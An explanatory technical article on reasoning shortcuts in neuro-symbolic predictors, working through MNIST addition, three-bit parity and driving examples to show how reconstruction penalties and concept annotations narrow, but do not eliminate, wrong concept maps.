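# Reconstruction objectives for grounding the concepts of neuro-symbolic models

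## How a model can predict every label correctly from the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. A neuro-symbolic predictor uses both to assign labels to inputs. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps an input such as a photograph to a few discrete concepts, and a given set of rules, the knowledge, determines which label follows from them. People can read the concepts, check the reasoning, and reuse the extractor for other tasks. These benefits depend on the concepts being right, and training on labels alone does not ensure this. One remedy is to add a second network and require it to rebuild the input from the concepts. How much this helps depends on how the concepts go wrong.

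### Adding two handwritten digits

The field's standard example is a task that Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DeepProbLog*. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits. The training set labels each pair only with the sum of its digits, so an image of a 4 next to an image of a 5 has the label 9. The network outputs a probability for each possible digit, and the rule of addition turns digits into a sum.

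Write x for the input, c for the concepts (here, a pair of digits) and y for the label. The model's label distribution is then

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x).

The network outputs p(c|x). The knowledge determines p(y|c), which is 1 if the two digits in c add up to y and 0 if they don't. So the probability of the label 9 is the total probability that the network assigns to the ten pairs that add up to 9, from (0,9) to (9,0). Training adjusts the network to maximize this total, and all ten pairs count equally towards it. A network that predicts (3,6) for an image of a 4 and a 5 therefore scores as well on this example as one that predicts (4,5).

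Predictors differ in how they use the knowledge. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, computes the sum above inside the model during both training and prediction. The Semantic Loss, defined in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), is a penalty on an ordinary network equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that its outputs satisfy the rule. Logic Tensor Networks translate the rule into fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, and are trained to increase the rule's degree of truth.

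Despite these differences, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that, when the concepts determine the label, all three methods share the same optimal solutions among extractors that commit to one answer per input. So if (3,6) is a perfect answer for one method, it is for the others too.

### Concept maps and reasoning shortcuts

To call a concept wrong, one needs something to compare it with. The ground-truth concepts, written g, are the ones that actually generated the input: the digits that somebody wrote down. The concept map α records which predicted concepts c the model gives to each g. In a model that works as intended, α(g) = g throughout. Now write β(c) for the label that the knowledge assigns to c. A model with concept map α gets every training label right exactly when

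β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The intended map always passes this test, but other maps can pass it too. A reasoning shortcut is a concept extractor that fits all training labels optimally even though its concepts differ from the ground truth.

A concept map that sends each g to exactly one c and reaches the best possible training loss is a deterministic optimum. A network can also reach that loss without being deterministic, for example by putting half its probability on (4,5) and half on (3,6), since both pairs sum to 9. But Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, showed for DeepProbLog that, on noiseless data, every optimum is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it is enough to count the deterministic optima. If there is only one, it is the intended map, and training that reaches an optimum must find it, but if there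 are more, training on labels gives no reason to expect the intended one.

### Merging and permuting

The count is easy to do by hand for a very small version of the addition task. In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use a training set with two examples: a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. The extractor applies the same network to each image separately, so the concept map is a list of the network's output for each digit. Here are the intended list and two others from the survey.

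| Digit in the image | Intended answer | Merging shortcut | Permuting shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum for the images 4 and 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Sum for the images 3 and 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

All three lists give both labels correctly. A merging shortcut maps different ground-truth concepts to the same predicted concept. In the third column, the model predicts "4" for both an image of a 2 and an image of a 5. A permuting shortcut keeps all the ground-truth concepts distinct but gives them the wrong names. In the last column, the model gives four different digits four different predictions, all wrong.

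These errors are common. Ten pairs of answers for the images of 4 and 5 add up to 9, and six pairs for the images of 3 and 2 add up to 5, so 60 lists fit the data perfectly. Only one is correct. Of the other 59, 24 merge at least two digits and 35 permute them.

The distinction matters in practice because merging, unlike permuting, destroys information. If the network writes "6" for every 5 and "3" for every 4, someone who notices can rename the symbols. Renaming can't repair the merged list, where "4" could mean either a 2 or a 5. Similarly, the survey says that attempts to work out what a model's concepts mean after training can succeed if the model has only shuffled the digits, but fail if it has collapsed several digits into one.

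### More data, better accuracy

Surely two training examples are the problem? In part, yes. It depends on what the additional data contain.

The test β(α(g)) = β(g) depends only on which combinations of digits occur, so more images of a pair already in the training set, such as a 4 beside a 5, rule out none of the 60 lists. New combinations can rule out many. Suppose, as the survey does, that the training set gains a pair of 5s labelled 10, and a 5 with a 3 labelled 8. The pair of 5s forces the answer 5 for an image of a 5. The image of a 4 must then yield 4, the image of a 3 must yield 3, and finally the image of a 2 must yield 2, which eliminates all 59 shortcuts.

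The same reasoning applies to the full addition task, which includes all hundred pairs of digits. A pair of images that both show the digit d has the label 2d. If the same network processes each image separately, its answer α(d) must satisfy α(d) + α(d) = 2d, so α(d) = d. In the original experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues trained on sums of single digits. This reasoning presumably explains why the resulting digit classifier also worked for adding three-digit numbers.

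The argument also depends on the network processing each image separately. A network that takes in both images at once can label the images 4 and 5 as (5,4), and the sum will still be correct. In the 2023 experiments of Marconato and colleagues, the training set contained every combination of digits, and the team trained models from different random starting points until it had 30 near-optimal ones for each method. Without separate processing, 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9 percent of those trained with the Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks learned a reasoning shortcut despite the exhaustive data. With a factorized extractor, which processes each object in the input separately, none of the models did.

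Other rules constrain the concepts less than addition does. For example, the label might be the parity of three bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd. There are eight combinations of bits, four for each label. An unrestricted concept map can send each odd combination to any of the four odd ones, and each even combination to any of the four even ones, and still predict every label correctly. That gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 deterministic optima, one of which is correct. This count assumes the training set already contains all eight combinations, so more examples would not reduce it.

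*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, which are ways of exchanging concept values that leave every constraint satisfied. For example, if the only digits are 0 to 3 and the rule requires two images to sum to 3, every pair that satisfies the rule still satisfies it after 0 is exchanged with 3 and 1 with 2. Collecting more examples of the same rule cannot remove such a symmetry.

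Higher label accuracy does not help, because a model that has learned a reasoning shortcut already has the best possible training loss. A larger network or longer training cannot lower that loss further, and accuracy will be just as high on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data. Detecting the error requires concept annotations, several independently trained models to compare, or a different task.

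### Reusing the concepts

The wrong concepts cause errors when the model is given a different task. If a model with the permuting shortcut from the table has to multiply instead of add, it returns 3 × 6 = 18 for the images 4 and 5 instead of 20. It also gets addition wrong on a new pair, returning 3 + 1 = 4 for the images 4 and 3 instead of 7.

Most of this literature uses an example from driving. A car must decide whether to stop or go based on a few yes-or-no concepts, including "red light" and "pedestrian". The knowledge includes the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the extractor reports a red light whenever either one is present and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops for pedestrians because the extractor reports them as red lights, so the label is correct for every combination of lights and pedestrians. This is a merging shortcut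 because the extractor gives the same description to a street with only a pedestrian and a street with only a red light. An extractor that always swapped the two names would be a permuting shortcut, and its labels would also all be correct.

Marconato and colleagues then put the same extractor into an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road during an emergency, the extractor outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on. The rules in both tasks are sound, but the extractor had learned the wrong concepts, and this error could not be detected from the first task.

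Shortcuts undermine explanation and formal verification as well as this kind of reuse. If the original car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light that isn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would apply to whatever the extractor labels as a pedestrian, which may not be one. The survey by Marconato and colleagues rightly notes that shortcuts are harmless when all anyone wants is accurate labels on the original task, but neuro-symbolic predictors are also meant to provide reusable concepts, explanations and formal guarantees.

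### Rebuilding the input

The test that all these maps pass checks only the labels. The input contains far more information than the label. For example, an image of a 2 looks different from an image of a 5, whatever sums they appear in. The standard way to use that information is an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns the input into a code, usually much smaller than the input, and the decoder turns the code back into an input. A reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt input is from the original, for instance by comparing the two images pixel by pixel, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. This requires no labels, because the input is its own target. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from that distribution. A second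 loss term keeps these distributions close to a simple fixed one, such as a bell curve. After training, one can draw a code from the fixed distribution and decode it into a new image.

A neuro-symbolic predictor's concept extractor can serve as the encoder, and its concepts can form part of the code. The code also includes style variables, which are continuous quantities for whatever the concepts leave out, such as the slant and thickness of the handwriting. The model then needs a decoder and a penalty for when the decoder reconstructs the input poorly.

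Under the merging shortcut in the table, images of a 2 and images of a 5 both reach the decoder as the symbol "4". If nothing else in the code distinguishes them, the decoder must produce the same output for both. Whether that output is a 2, a 5 or a blur between them, it will be wrong for at least one of the digits. The reconstruction loss therefore penalizes this shortcut, even though every predicted sum is correct.

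## The reconstruction penalty and what it guarantees

Marconato and colleagues proved in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that, under certain assumptions, a model that merges concepts cannot reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Their argument also gives the number of wrong concept maps that remain, which is large for most tasks.

### The formula

For an input x, the concept extractor outputs a distribution p(c|x) over concepts, and a second output of the encoder gives a distribution p(z|x) over the style variables. The encoder treats the two as independent, so p(c,z|x) = p(c|x) p(z|x). The decoder defines p(x|c,z), the probability of each possible input given a code. The reconstruction penalty is

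R(x) = −E_{(c,z)~p(c,z|x)} [log p(x|c,z)].

The reconstruction penalty is the average negative log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input x, taken over many codes (c,z) drawn from the encoder's output. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance for each pixel, the negative log-probability for each draw equals, up to constants, the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels.

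Training adds the penalty to the label loss. For DeepProbLog, the quantity to minimize is the average over the training data of

−log p(y|x) + η R(x),

where the weight η is a positive number that the designer chooses.

In theory, the weight η does not affect which models are optimal. The intended concept map predicts every label correctly and, with a good enough decoder, allows perfect reconstruction. Because one model can minimize both terms at once, a model must minimize both to minimize their weighted sum, whatever the weight. In practice, training stops short of the minimum, and η then determines how much extra label loss a given improvement in reconstruction can offset.

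Marconato and colleagues tried six weights between 0.1 and 10. Among the settings with the best label predictions on held-out data, they chose those with the lowest penalty. This procedure is reasonable when nobody has labeled the concepts. But it cannot select against permuted concepts, because a shortcut that permutes the concepts can do as well as the intended concepts on both criteria.

### Two assumptions

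The theorem needs an assumption about the data and another about the networks.

The data must come from a function f that turns the ground-truth concepts g and a style s into an input, x = f(g,s). This function must vary smoothly with s. It must also be invertible, meaning that no two combinations of concepts and style produce the same input, so every input contains enough information to recover its concepts. A scrawl that one person writes as a 4 and another as a 9 violates invertibility, as does a street scene in which a truck completely hides a pedestrian.

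The networks must keep concepts and style apart. The predicted concepts c may depend on which digits are in the image but not on the handwriting, and the style variables z may depend on the handwriting but not on the digits. The decoder must likewise take the digits from c alone and the handwriting from z alone. In symbols,

p(c,z|g,s) = p(c|g) p(z|s) and p(g,s|c,z) = p(g|c) p(s|z).

Here p(g|c) is the probability that the decoder's picture shows the digits g when the decoder receives the concepts c.

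This second assumption is strong, and the penalty does not enforce it. If z also encoded the digit's identity, the decoder could draw both a 2 and a 5 correctly from the same symbol, and the guarantee would fail.

### The proof

Below, g and c are concept vectors that each list all of an input's concepts, such as both digits of a pair or all the yes-or-no answers for a street scene.

Start with the average penalty over all inputs. Since every input is f(g,s) for some concepts and some style, averaging over inputs amounts to averaging over g and s. The separation of concepts and style turns the decoder's probability into a product, p(g|c) p(s|z), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

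E[R] = −E_g E_{c~p(c|g)} [log p(g|c)] − E_s E_{z~p(z|s)} [log p(s|z)].

The part with s and z measures how well the model reproduces style. It contains no concepts, so it doesn't affect which concept maps are optimal, and Marconato and colleagues drop it. This leaves the concept term, −E_g E_{c~p(c|g)} [log p(g|c)].

The concept term cannot be negative, because p(g|c) is at most 1. It is zero exactly when p(g|c) = 1 for every g in the training data and every c that the extractor outputs for that g with positive probability. The decoder must therefore reconstruct g with certainty from each such c.

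Suppose that the extractor outputs the same c for two different vectors, g′ and g″. Perfect decoding would require both p(g′|c) = 1 and p(g″|c) = 1. But these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 for a fixed c, so perfect decoding is possible only if the extractor outputs a different c for each g.

For a deterministic extractor with concept map α, it follows that α(g′) ≠ α(g″) whenever g′ and g″ are different vectors from the training data, so α is injective on that data. Conversely, if α is injective on the training data, a decoder can invert it and recover every g. The injective maps are therefore exactly the deterministic optima of the reconstruction penalty (Proposition 6 in the paper).

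We can also calculate the penalty for merging. For a given extractor, the best decoder reduces the concept term to the conditional entropy of g given c, which is the uncertainty about g that remains once c is known. Suppose each input is a single digit, and the extractor outputs "4" for both 2s and 5s. If the two digits are equally common, the best decoder assigns each a probability of one half. The concept term is then −log ½, or about 0.69, for every image of a 2 or a 5, and further decoder training cannot reduce it.

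The condition α(g′) ≠ α(g″) has two limits. It covers only concept vectors that occur in the training data, so a map may send any other vector anywhere, including to a c already in use. It also applies only to whole vectors, so keeping all pairs of digits apart does not by itself keep all digits apart, which matters in tasks that train on only a few even and a few odd pairs.

### Counting the remaining optima

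Proposition 6 does not use the rules. Identifying the concept maps that minimize both losses requires combining injectivity with the condition that every label is correct. It also requires assuming that each concept vector has exactly one label, as each pair of digits has one sum.

The count is simplest when every concept vector occurs in the training data and the extractor can represent any concept map. Write C_y for the set of concept vectors that have the label y, and |C_y| for their number. A map predicts every label correctly if it sends each vector in C_y to some vector in C_y. With labels alone, each of the |C_y| vectors can go to any of |C_y| places, which gives |C_y|^|C_y| possibilities for that label. The choices for different labels are independent, so the number of deterministic optima is

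∏_y |C_y|^|C_y|.

With perfect reconstruction, no two vectors may go to the same place. The first vector in C_y has |C_y| options, the next has one fewer, and the last has only one. The product shrinks to

∏_y |C_y|!.

The following table shows how much a single label contributes to each product.

| Concept vectors that share the label | Labels alone | Labels and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
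| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 |
| 4 | 256 | 24 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 |

A small example is the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The car must stop in three situations: a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. It may go only when there is neither. Labels alone therefore allow 3³ × 1 = 27 optima, and reconstruction reduces them to 6. It excludes the extractor that reports a red light in all three stopping situations, but not the one that swaps the names "red light" and "pedestrian".

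The two columns of the table agree only in the first row. Both products equal 1 only if every label belongs to a single concept vector, and in that case labels alone already determine the concepts. So when the training data contain every combination and the extractor is unrestricted, adding reconstruction to a task with several optima always removes some of the wrong maps but never all of them.

The reconstruction penalty can still leave an enormous number of deterministic optima. In the full addition task, ten pairs of digits sum to 9, nine sum to 8, nine sum to 10, and so on down to a single pair each for 0 and 18. For an extractor that processes both images at once, labels alone allow about 5 × 10⁷⁸ deterministic optima, and adding reconstruction reduces this to about 10⁴⁹.

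### The parity of three bits

In the three-bit parity task, the vectors 000, 011, 101 and 110 have the label 0, and 001, 010, 100 and 111 have the label 1.

An unrestricted concept map can send each of the eight vectors to any of the eight, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 maps. Reconstruction alone leaves the 8! = 40,320 injective maps, and labels alone leave 65,536. Together they leave 4! × 4! = 576, one of which is correct.

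Reconstruction thus eliminates more than 99 percent of the maps that labels allow, but the remaining maps are no more accurate on average. In both the original set of 65,536 maps and the remaining 576, each vector has four equally common destinations, one of which is itself. A map chosen at random from either set gets two of the eight vectors right on average, so the number of remaining optima is a poor guide to their accuracy. Training does not choose among optima at random, and real models may do better or worse than this average.

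The type of error does change, since all 575 wrong survivors are permuting shortcuts. Renaming can repair them, but only with a separate entry for each whole vector, because a survivor may, for example, swap 000 and 011 and leave the other six vectors unchanged.

Marconato and colleagues tried the task with DeepProbLog in their workshop paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. They removed perception from the problem by giving the extractor, a small neural network, the three true bits instead of an image. A second small network had to recover those bits from the extractor's output. The extractor could have solved the whole task by copying its input.

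When trained on parity labels alone, the extractor reached an optimum with wrong bits. With the reconstruction term added, the model reached an optimum of both losses, predicting every parity correctly and recovering the input through the decoder, but the extracted bits were still wrong.

The published result is one table of predicted against true bits for each of the two objectives. The tables show that training can end in a permuting shortcut even when the model could copy the input, but not how often this happens. The frequency is better documented for training without reconstruction. In the larger set of experiments that Marconato and colleagues published the same year, all 30 near-optimal parity models with unrestricted extractors had learned a shortcut for each of the three methods tested.

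These problems depend heavily on the extractor being able to process all three bits at once. If a single function α processes each bit separately, two examples are enough to determine it. The input 000 has the label 0, so α(0) must be 0. The input 001 has the label 1, so α(1) must then be 1. Without a decoder, the number of optima falls from 65,536 to 1. In the same experiments, none of the parity models with such a factorized extractor learned a shortcut.

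The two product formulas do not apply to factorized extractors, and Marconato and colleagues found no comparably compact formula for them. Model counting, in which software counts the solutions of a logical formula, can still give the number. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a tool, countrss, that approximates this count for larger tasks.

### Adding concept labels

If reconstruction keeps concepts distinct but cannot determine their names, we can supplement it by labeling the concepts of some training examples. Suppose that for each label y, we annotate every concept in examples of ν_y different concept vectors. An extra loss term then penalizes the extractor when it disagrees with these annotations.

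Each annotated vector now has only one possible destination, which leaves |C_y| − ν_y vectors undetermined for the label y. Without reconstruction, each of them can still go to any of the |C_y| vectors with that label. With reconstruction, they have to share the |C_y| − ν_y places that the annotated vectors do not occupy. The numbers of deterministic optima are

∏_y |C_y|^(|C_y| − ν_y) without reconstruction, and

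∏_y (|C_y| − ν_y)! with it.

For three-bit parity, the formulas give the following results. The table also shows how many of the eight vectors are correct, averaged over all the optima.

| Annotated vectors per label | Optima without reconstruction | Optima with reconstruction | Average correct without | Average correct with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 36 | 3.5 | 4 |
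| 2 | 256 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Reconstruction raises the average only once there are some annotations. Without reconstruction, an annotation fixes one vector and has no effect on the others. With reconstruction, it also prevents the other vectors from going to the same place, so they have fewer wrong options. With three annotated vectors per label, only one place is left for the fourth, so the map must be correct. Without reconstruction, each fourth vector could go to any of four places, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 optima.

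However, reconstruction saves few annotations. For parity with three bits, it reduces the number of vectors to annotate from eight to six, and with ten bits it would reduce the number from 1,024 to 1,022. In general, it saves one vector for each label shared by more than one vector. In the addition task, an unrestricted extractor would need annotations for 81 of the 100 digit pairs with reconstruction and 98 without it.

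Marconato and colleagues concluded in the workshop paper that the number of annotations needed grows linearly with the number of possible concept combinations. The number of combinations doubles with every additional yes-or-no concept. They expected carefully chosen annotations to work better when combined with restrictions on the model, particularly factorized extractors. A factorized extractor that learns from an annotation what a 4 looks like can use this in every pair that contains a 4.

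In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) obtained a similar result without a decoder. Their model represents each input as a point in a space of learned features and predicts the concept whose prototype is nearest. A prototype is the average position of a few annotated examples. To count the deterministic optima, they adopt Marconato and colleagues' assumptions about inputs and labels and also assume that inputs with different concepts are nearest to different prototypes. Like reconstruction in Proposition 6, this last assumption excludes merging but still allows each prototype to have the wrong name. The annotated examples then determine the names. Because the model handles each group of mutually exclusive concepts separately, an annotated example determines a concept's name in every combination where it appears.

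### Imperfect and random extractors

Proposition 6 applies to deterministic extractors that reach the exact minimum of the penalty. Trained networks usually only come close, and a model can come very close while merging rare concept vectors. If two concept vectors each make up a fraction q of the data, merging them adds 2q × 0.69 to the average penalty. This is about 0.14 if each vector accounts for a tenth of the data, but about 0.0014 if each accounts for a thousandth, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary errors of an image decoder. A low average penalty is therefore weak evidence that the extractor handles rare situations correctly, even if a mistake there would be serious.

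No existing theory fully covers this case. The survey distinguishes identifiability results, such as the counts above, which describe exact optima, from results in statistical learning theory, which bound the errors of models that fall short of an optimum. Combining the two is still an open problem.

Proposition 6 counts only deterministic extractors, but its proof also has consequences for random ones. A DeepProbLog model trained only on labels can mix optimal maps without increasing its loss. With a reconstruction penalty, mixing can increase the loss. For example, a mixture of the correct map with one that exchanges 000 and 011 would sometimes output 000 for both vectors, and the decoder could not distinguish them.

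When all eight vectors occur in training, perfect reconstruction rules out random extractors. Each ground-truth vector must have at least one predicted vector that it shares with no other, and there are only eight predicted vectors, so each has exactly one. When some vectors are missing from the training data, a ground-truth vector can have more than one. If training includes only 000 and 001, for example, the extractor can split its probability between predicting 000 and 011 in any proportion when the ground truth is 000. Both predictions have the right parity, and the decoder can learn to reconstruct the input for 000 from either. Infinitely many random extractors therefore minimize both losses, and the count includes none of them.

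The survey recommends that a model unable to determine a concept spread its probability over the possible interpretations, so that users can see which predictions to distrust. An extractor that permits perfect reconstruction on complete data cannot do this, because it excludes randomness. If it has learned a permuting shortcut, it assigns probability 1 to the wrong concepts.

### Reaching the optimum

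The theorem describes the optima but does not show that training will find one. Marconato and colleagues warn that minimizing the reconstruction penalty can be difficult, especially for complex inputs. Combining several extra losses can also make training hard and require careful tuning, according to the survey. In theory, the intended map minimizes both the label loss and the penalty, but away from the optimum a change to the network can improve one and worsen the other. In some experiments on images, label accuracy fell when the team added the penalty.

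Andolfi and Giunchiglia are also skeptical, writing that reconstruction works only in limited settings and fails on harder tasks such as those in rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn both the rules and the concepts. They derived conditions that guarantee such a model recovers both, and found that existing methods often failed to meet these conditions in practice, even with several remedies combined.

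## Distinguishing whole inputs versus distinguishing individual symbols

Proposition 6 only requires different pairs of digits to get different pairs of symbols, but someone who wants to read or reuse the concepts needs different digits to get different symbols. Both properties are called "injective".

If every digit has its own symbol, then every pair of digits has its own pair of symbols. The converse holds when the training data contain all hundred pairs. Suppose a shared classifier outputs "4" for both 0 and 8. The pairs (0,6) and (8,6) then get the same two symbols, and a decoder cannot draw both correctly. But if 8 never appears beside 6 in training, this conflict does not arise, and the classifier may be able to merge 0 and 8 without increasing the reconstruction error.

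### The MNIST-EvenOdd task

Marconato and colleagues built a biased version of the addition task, MNIST-EvenOdd, in which training never mixes even and odd digits. The training sums are

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12,

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12.

Each pair of digits occurs in both orders, so training covers 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. The 6,720 training examples only repeat these 16 combinations in different handwriting. No digit appears beside itself, so the argument from doubles that settles the full addition task does not work here.

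Suppose one shared classifier reads both images, and let α(d) be the symbol it gives to the digit d. The even digits have to satisfy four equations in five unknowns, which leaves one free choice, say α(4). The equations for 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 give α(6) = 10 − α(4) and α(8) = 12 − α(4), and the other two then give α(0) = α(4) − 4 and α(2) = α(4) − 2. Since α(0) cannot be negative and α(4) cannot exceed 9, α(4) must lie between 4 and 9, and all six of these values satisfy the equations with valid digits.

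| α(4) | α(0) | α(2) | α(6) | α(8) | Even digits that share a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 and 6; 4 and 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 and 6; 2 and 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 and 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | none |

Likewise, choosing α(9) determines α for the other odd digits: α(1) = 10 − α(9), α(3) = 12 − α(9), α(5) = α(9) − 4 and α(7) = α(9) − 2.

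| α(9) | α(1) | α(3) | α(5) | α(7) | Odd digits that share a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 and 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 and 5; 3 and 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 and 7; 3 and 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | none |

No training sum mixes even and odd digits, so any row of the first table can be combined with any row of the second. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 digit maps that fit every training label, of which one is correct and 35 are shortcuts.

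The appendix to the 2023 paper gives a different number, 7 × 7 = 49. Marconato and colleagues reject 0, 1 and 3 as values of α(8) and count the seven that remain. But α(8) = 3 is valid, as the last row of the first table shows. They also keep two invalid values, since α(8) = 2 would require α(4) = 10 and α(8) = 9 would require α(0) = −1. The valid values are 3 to 8, which makes six per half. The error does not affect the paper's point that shortcuts exist, although the omitted row is half of the most persistent shortcut.

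The shared classifier keeps the count down to 36. An extractor that reads both images at once could map each training pair to any digit pair with the same sum. Seven digit pairs sum to 6, nine to 10 and seven to 12. Four training pairs sum to 6, eight to 10 and four to 12, so this extractor has 7⁸ × 9⁸ options, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, on the training pairs alone.

### Separate digits or separate pairs

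Suppose first that every digit must have its own symbol. Within each half, only the rows marked "none" qualify, so α(4) is 4 or 9, and α(9) is 9 or 4. The two halves must also use different symbols. If α(4) = 4, the even digits take all the even symbols and leave the odd ones for the odd digits, which gives the correct map. If α(4) = 9, the even digits take the odd symbols and leave the even ones for the odd digits. This second map is d → d + 5 (mod 10). It turns 0 + 6 into 5 + 1 and 4 + 8 into 9 + 3, and all the sums stay the same. So two of the 36 maps remain, the correct one and this swap.

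Now suppose only that the 16 training pairs must get different pairs of symbols, as Proposition 6 guarantees. The published counts do not cover this case, but the two tables are enough to work it out.

The two halves can first be checked separately. Every training pair occurs in both orders, so its two digits need different symbols; otherwise, a decoder could not distinguish (4,6) from (6,4). This excludes α(4) = 5, where 4 and 6 share a symbol, α(4) = 6, where 4 and 8 do, and α(4) = 7, where 0 and 6 do. Among the odd digits, it excludes α(9) = 7, 6 and 5 for the same reason. The three rows that remain in each table, α(4) = 4, 8 or 9 and α(9) = 9, 8 or 4, produce no collisions within their own half.

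Next, we combine the halves. In each remaining row, the symbols are either all even or all odd. In every all-even row, the two sums of 10 are 2 + 8 and 4 + 6, in some order. If both halves used even symbols, an even pair and an odd pair would get the same code. The same happens if both halves use odd symbols, because the sums are then 1 + 9 and 3 + 7. So one half must use even symbols and the other odd, which leaves four combinations.

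| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Swap | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Map that merges 0 and 8 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Map that merges 3 and 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |

The two extra maps are merging shortcuts, which reconstruction is supposed to exclude. They survive because a decoder can use the other digit's symbol to tell the merged digits apart. In the map that merges 0 and 8, both digits become "4". In training, 0 appears only beside 6, which becomes "2", while 8 appears only beside 2 and 4, which become "6" and "8". A decoder that receives both symbols can learn to draw "4" as a 0 when the other symbol is "2" and as an 8 otherwise. It will then redraw every training image perfectly. In the other map, 3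 and 5 both become "4", and the decoder can use the other symbol in the same way.

The merging causes errors on new pairs. When the model that merges 0 and 8 is given an image of an 8 beside a 6, it outputs "4" and "2", the same symbols as for a 0 beside a 6. It therefore predicts a sum of 6 instead of 14, and the decoder draws a 0 and a 6. Renaming the symbols cannot fix this or any other merging shortcut.

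### Counts for other tasks

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Akihiro Takemura and two co-authors counted the shortcuts in eight rsbench tasks with and without the condition that each digit has its own symbol. Comparing the counts gives an indication of how much this condition helps in general. They used answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver lists every assignment that satisfies a set of rules.

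Their encoding gives each network output exactly one concept label. The digit tasks have one output for each digit, and each training sum becomes a rule that forbids any assignment with the wrong total. Another rule removes the intended map, so every solution the solver lists is a shortcut. The basic version lets several outputs share a label, while the one-to-one version also requires exactly one output to use each label. The solver stopped after 10,000 solutions, so an entry of "at least 10,000" means it reached this cap.

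| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts if outputs may share labels | Shortcuts with one-to-one labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

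The figures for MNIST-EvenOdd match the enumeration above, with 35 shortcuts among 36 maps and only one shortcut, the swap, when every digit has its own symbol.

MNIST-XOR gains nothing because its only shortcut swaps 0 and 1, which is already a one-to-one mapping. The same example appears in the survey by Marconato and colleagues. The label indicates whether two bits differ, so flipping both never changes it. If the extractor reads both bits at once rather than separately, there are 15 shortcuts, according to the survey.

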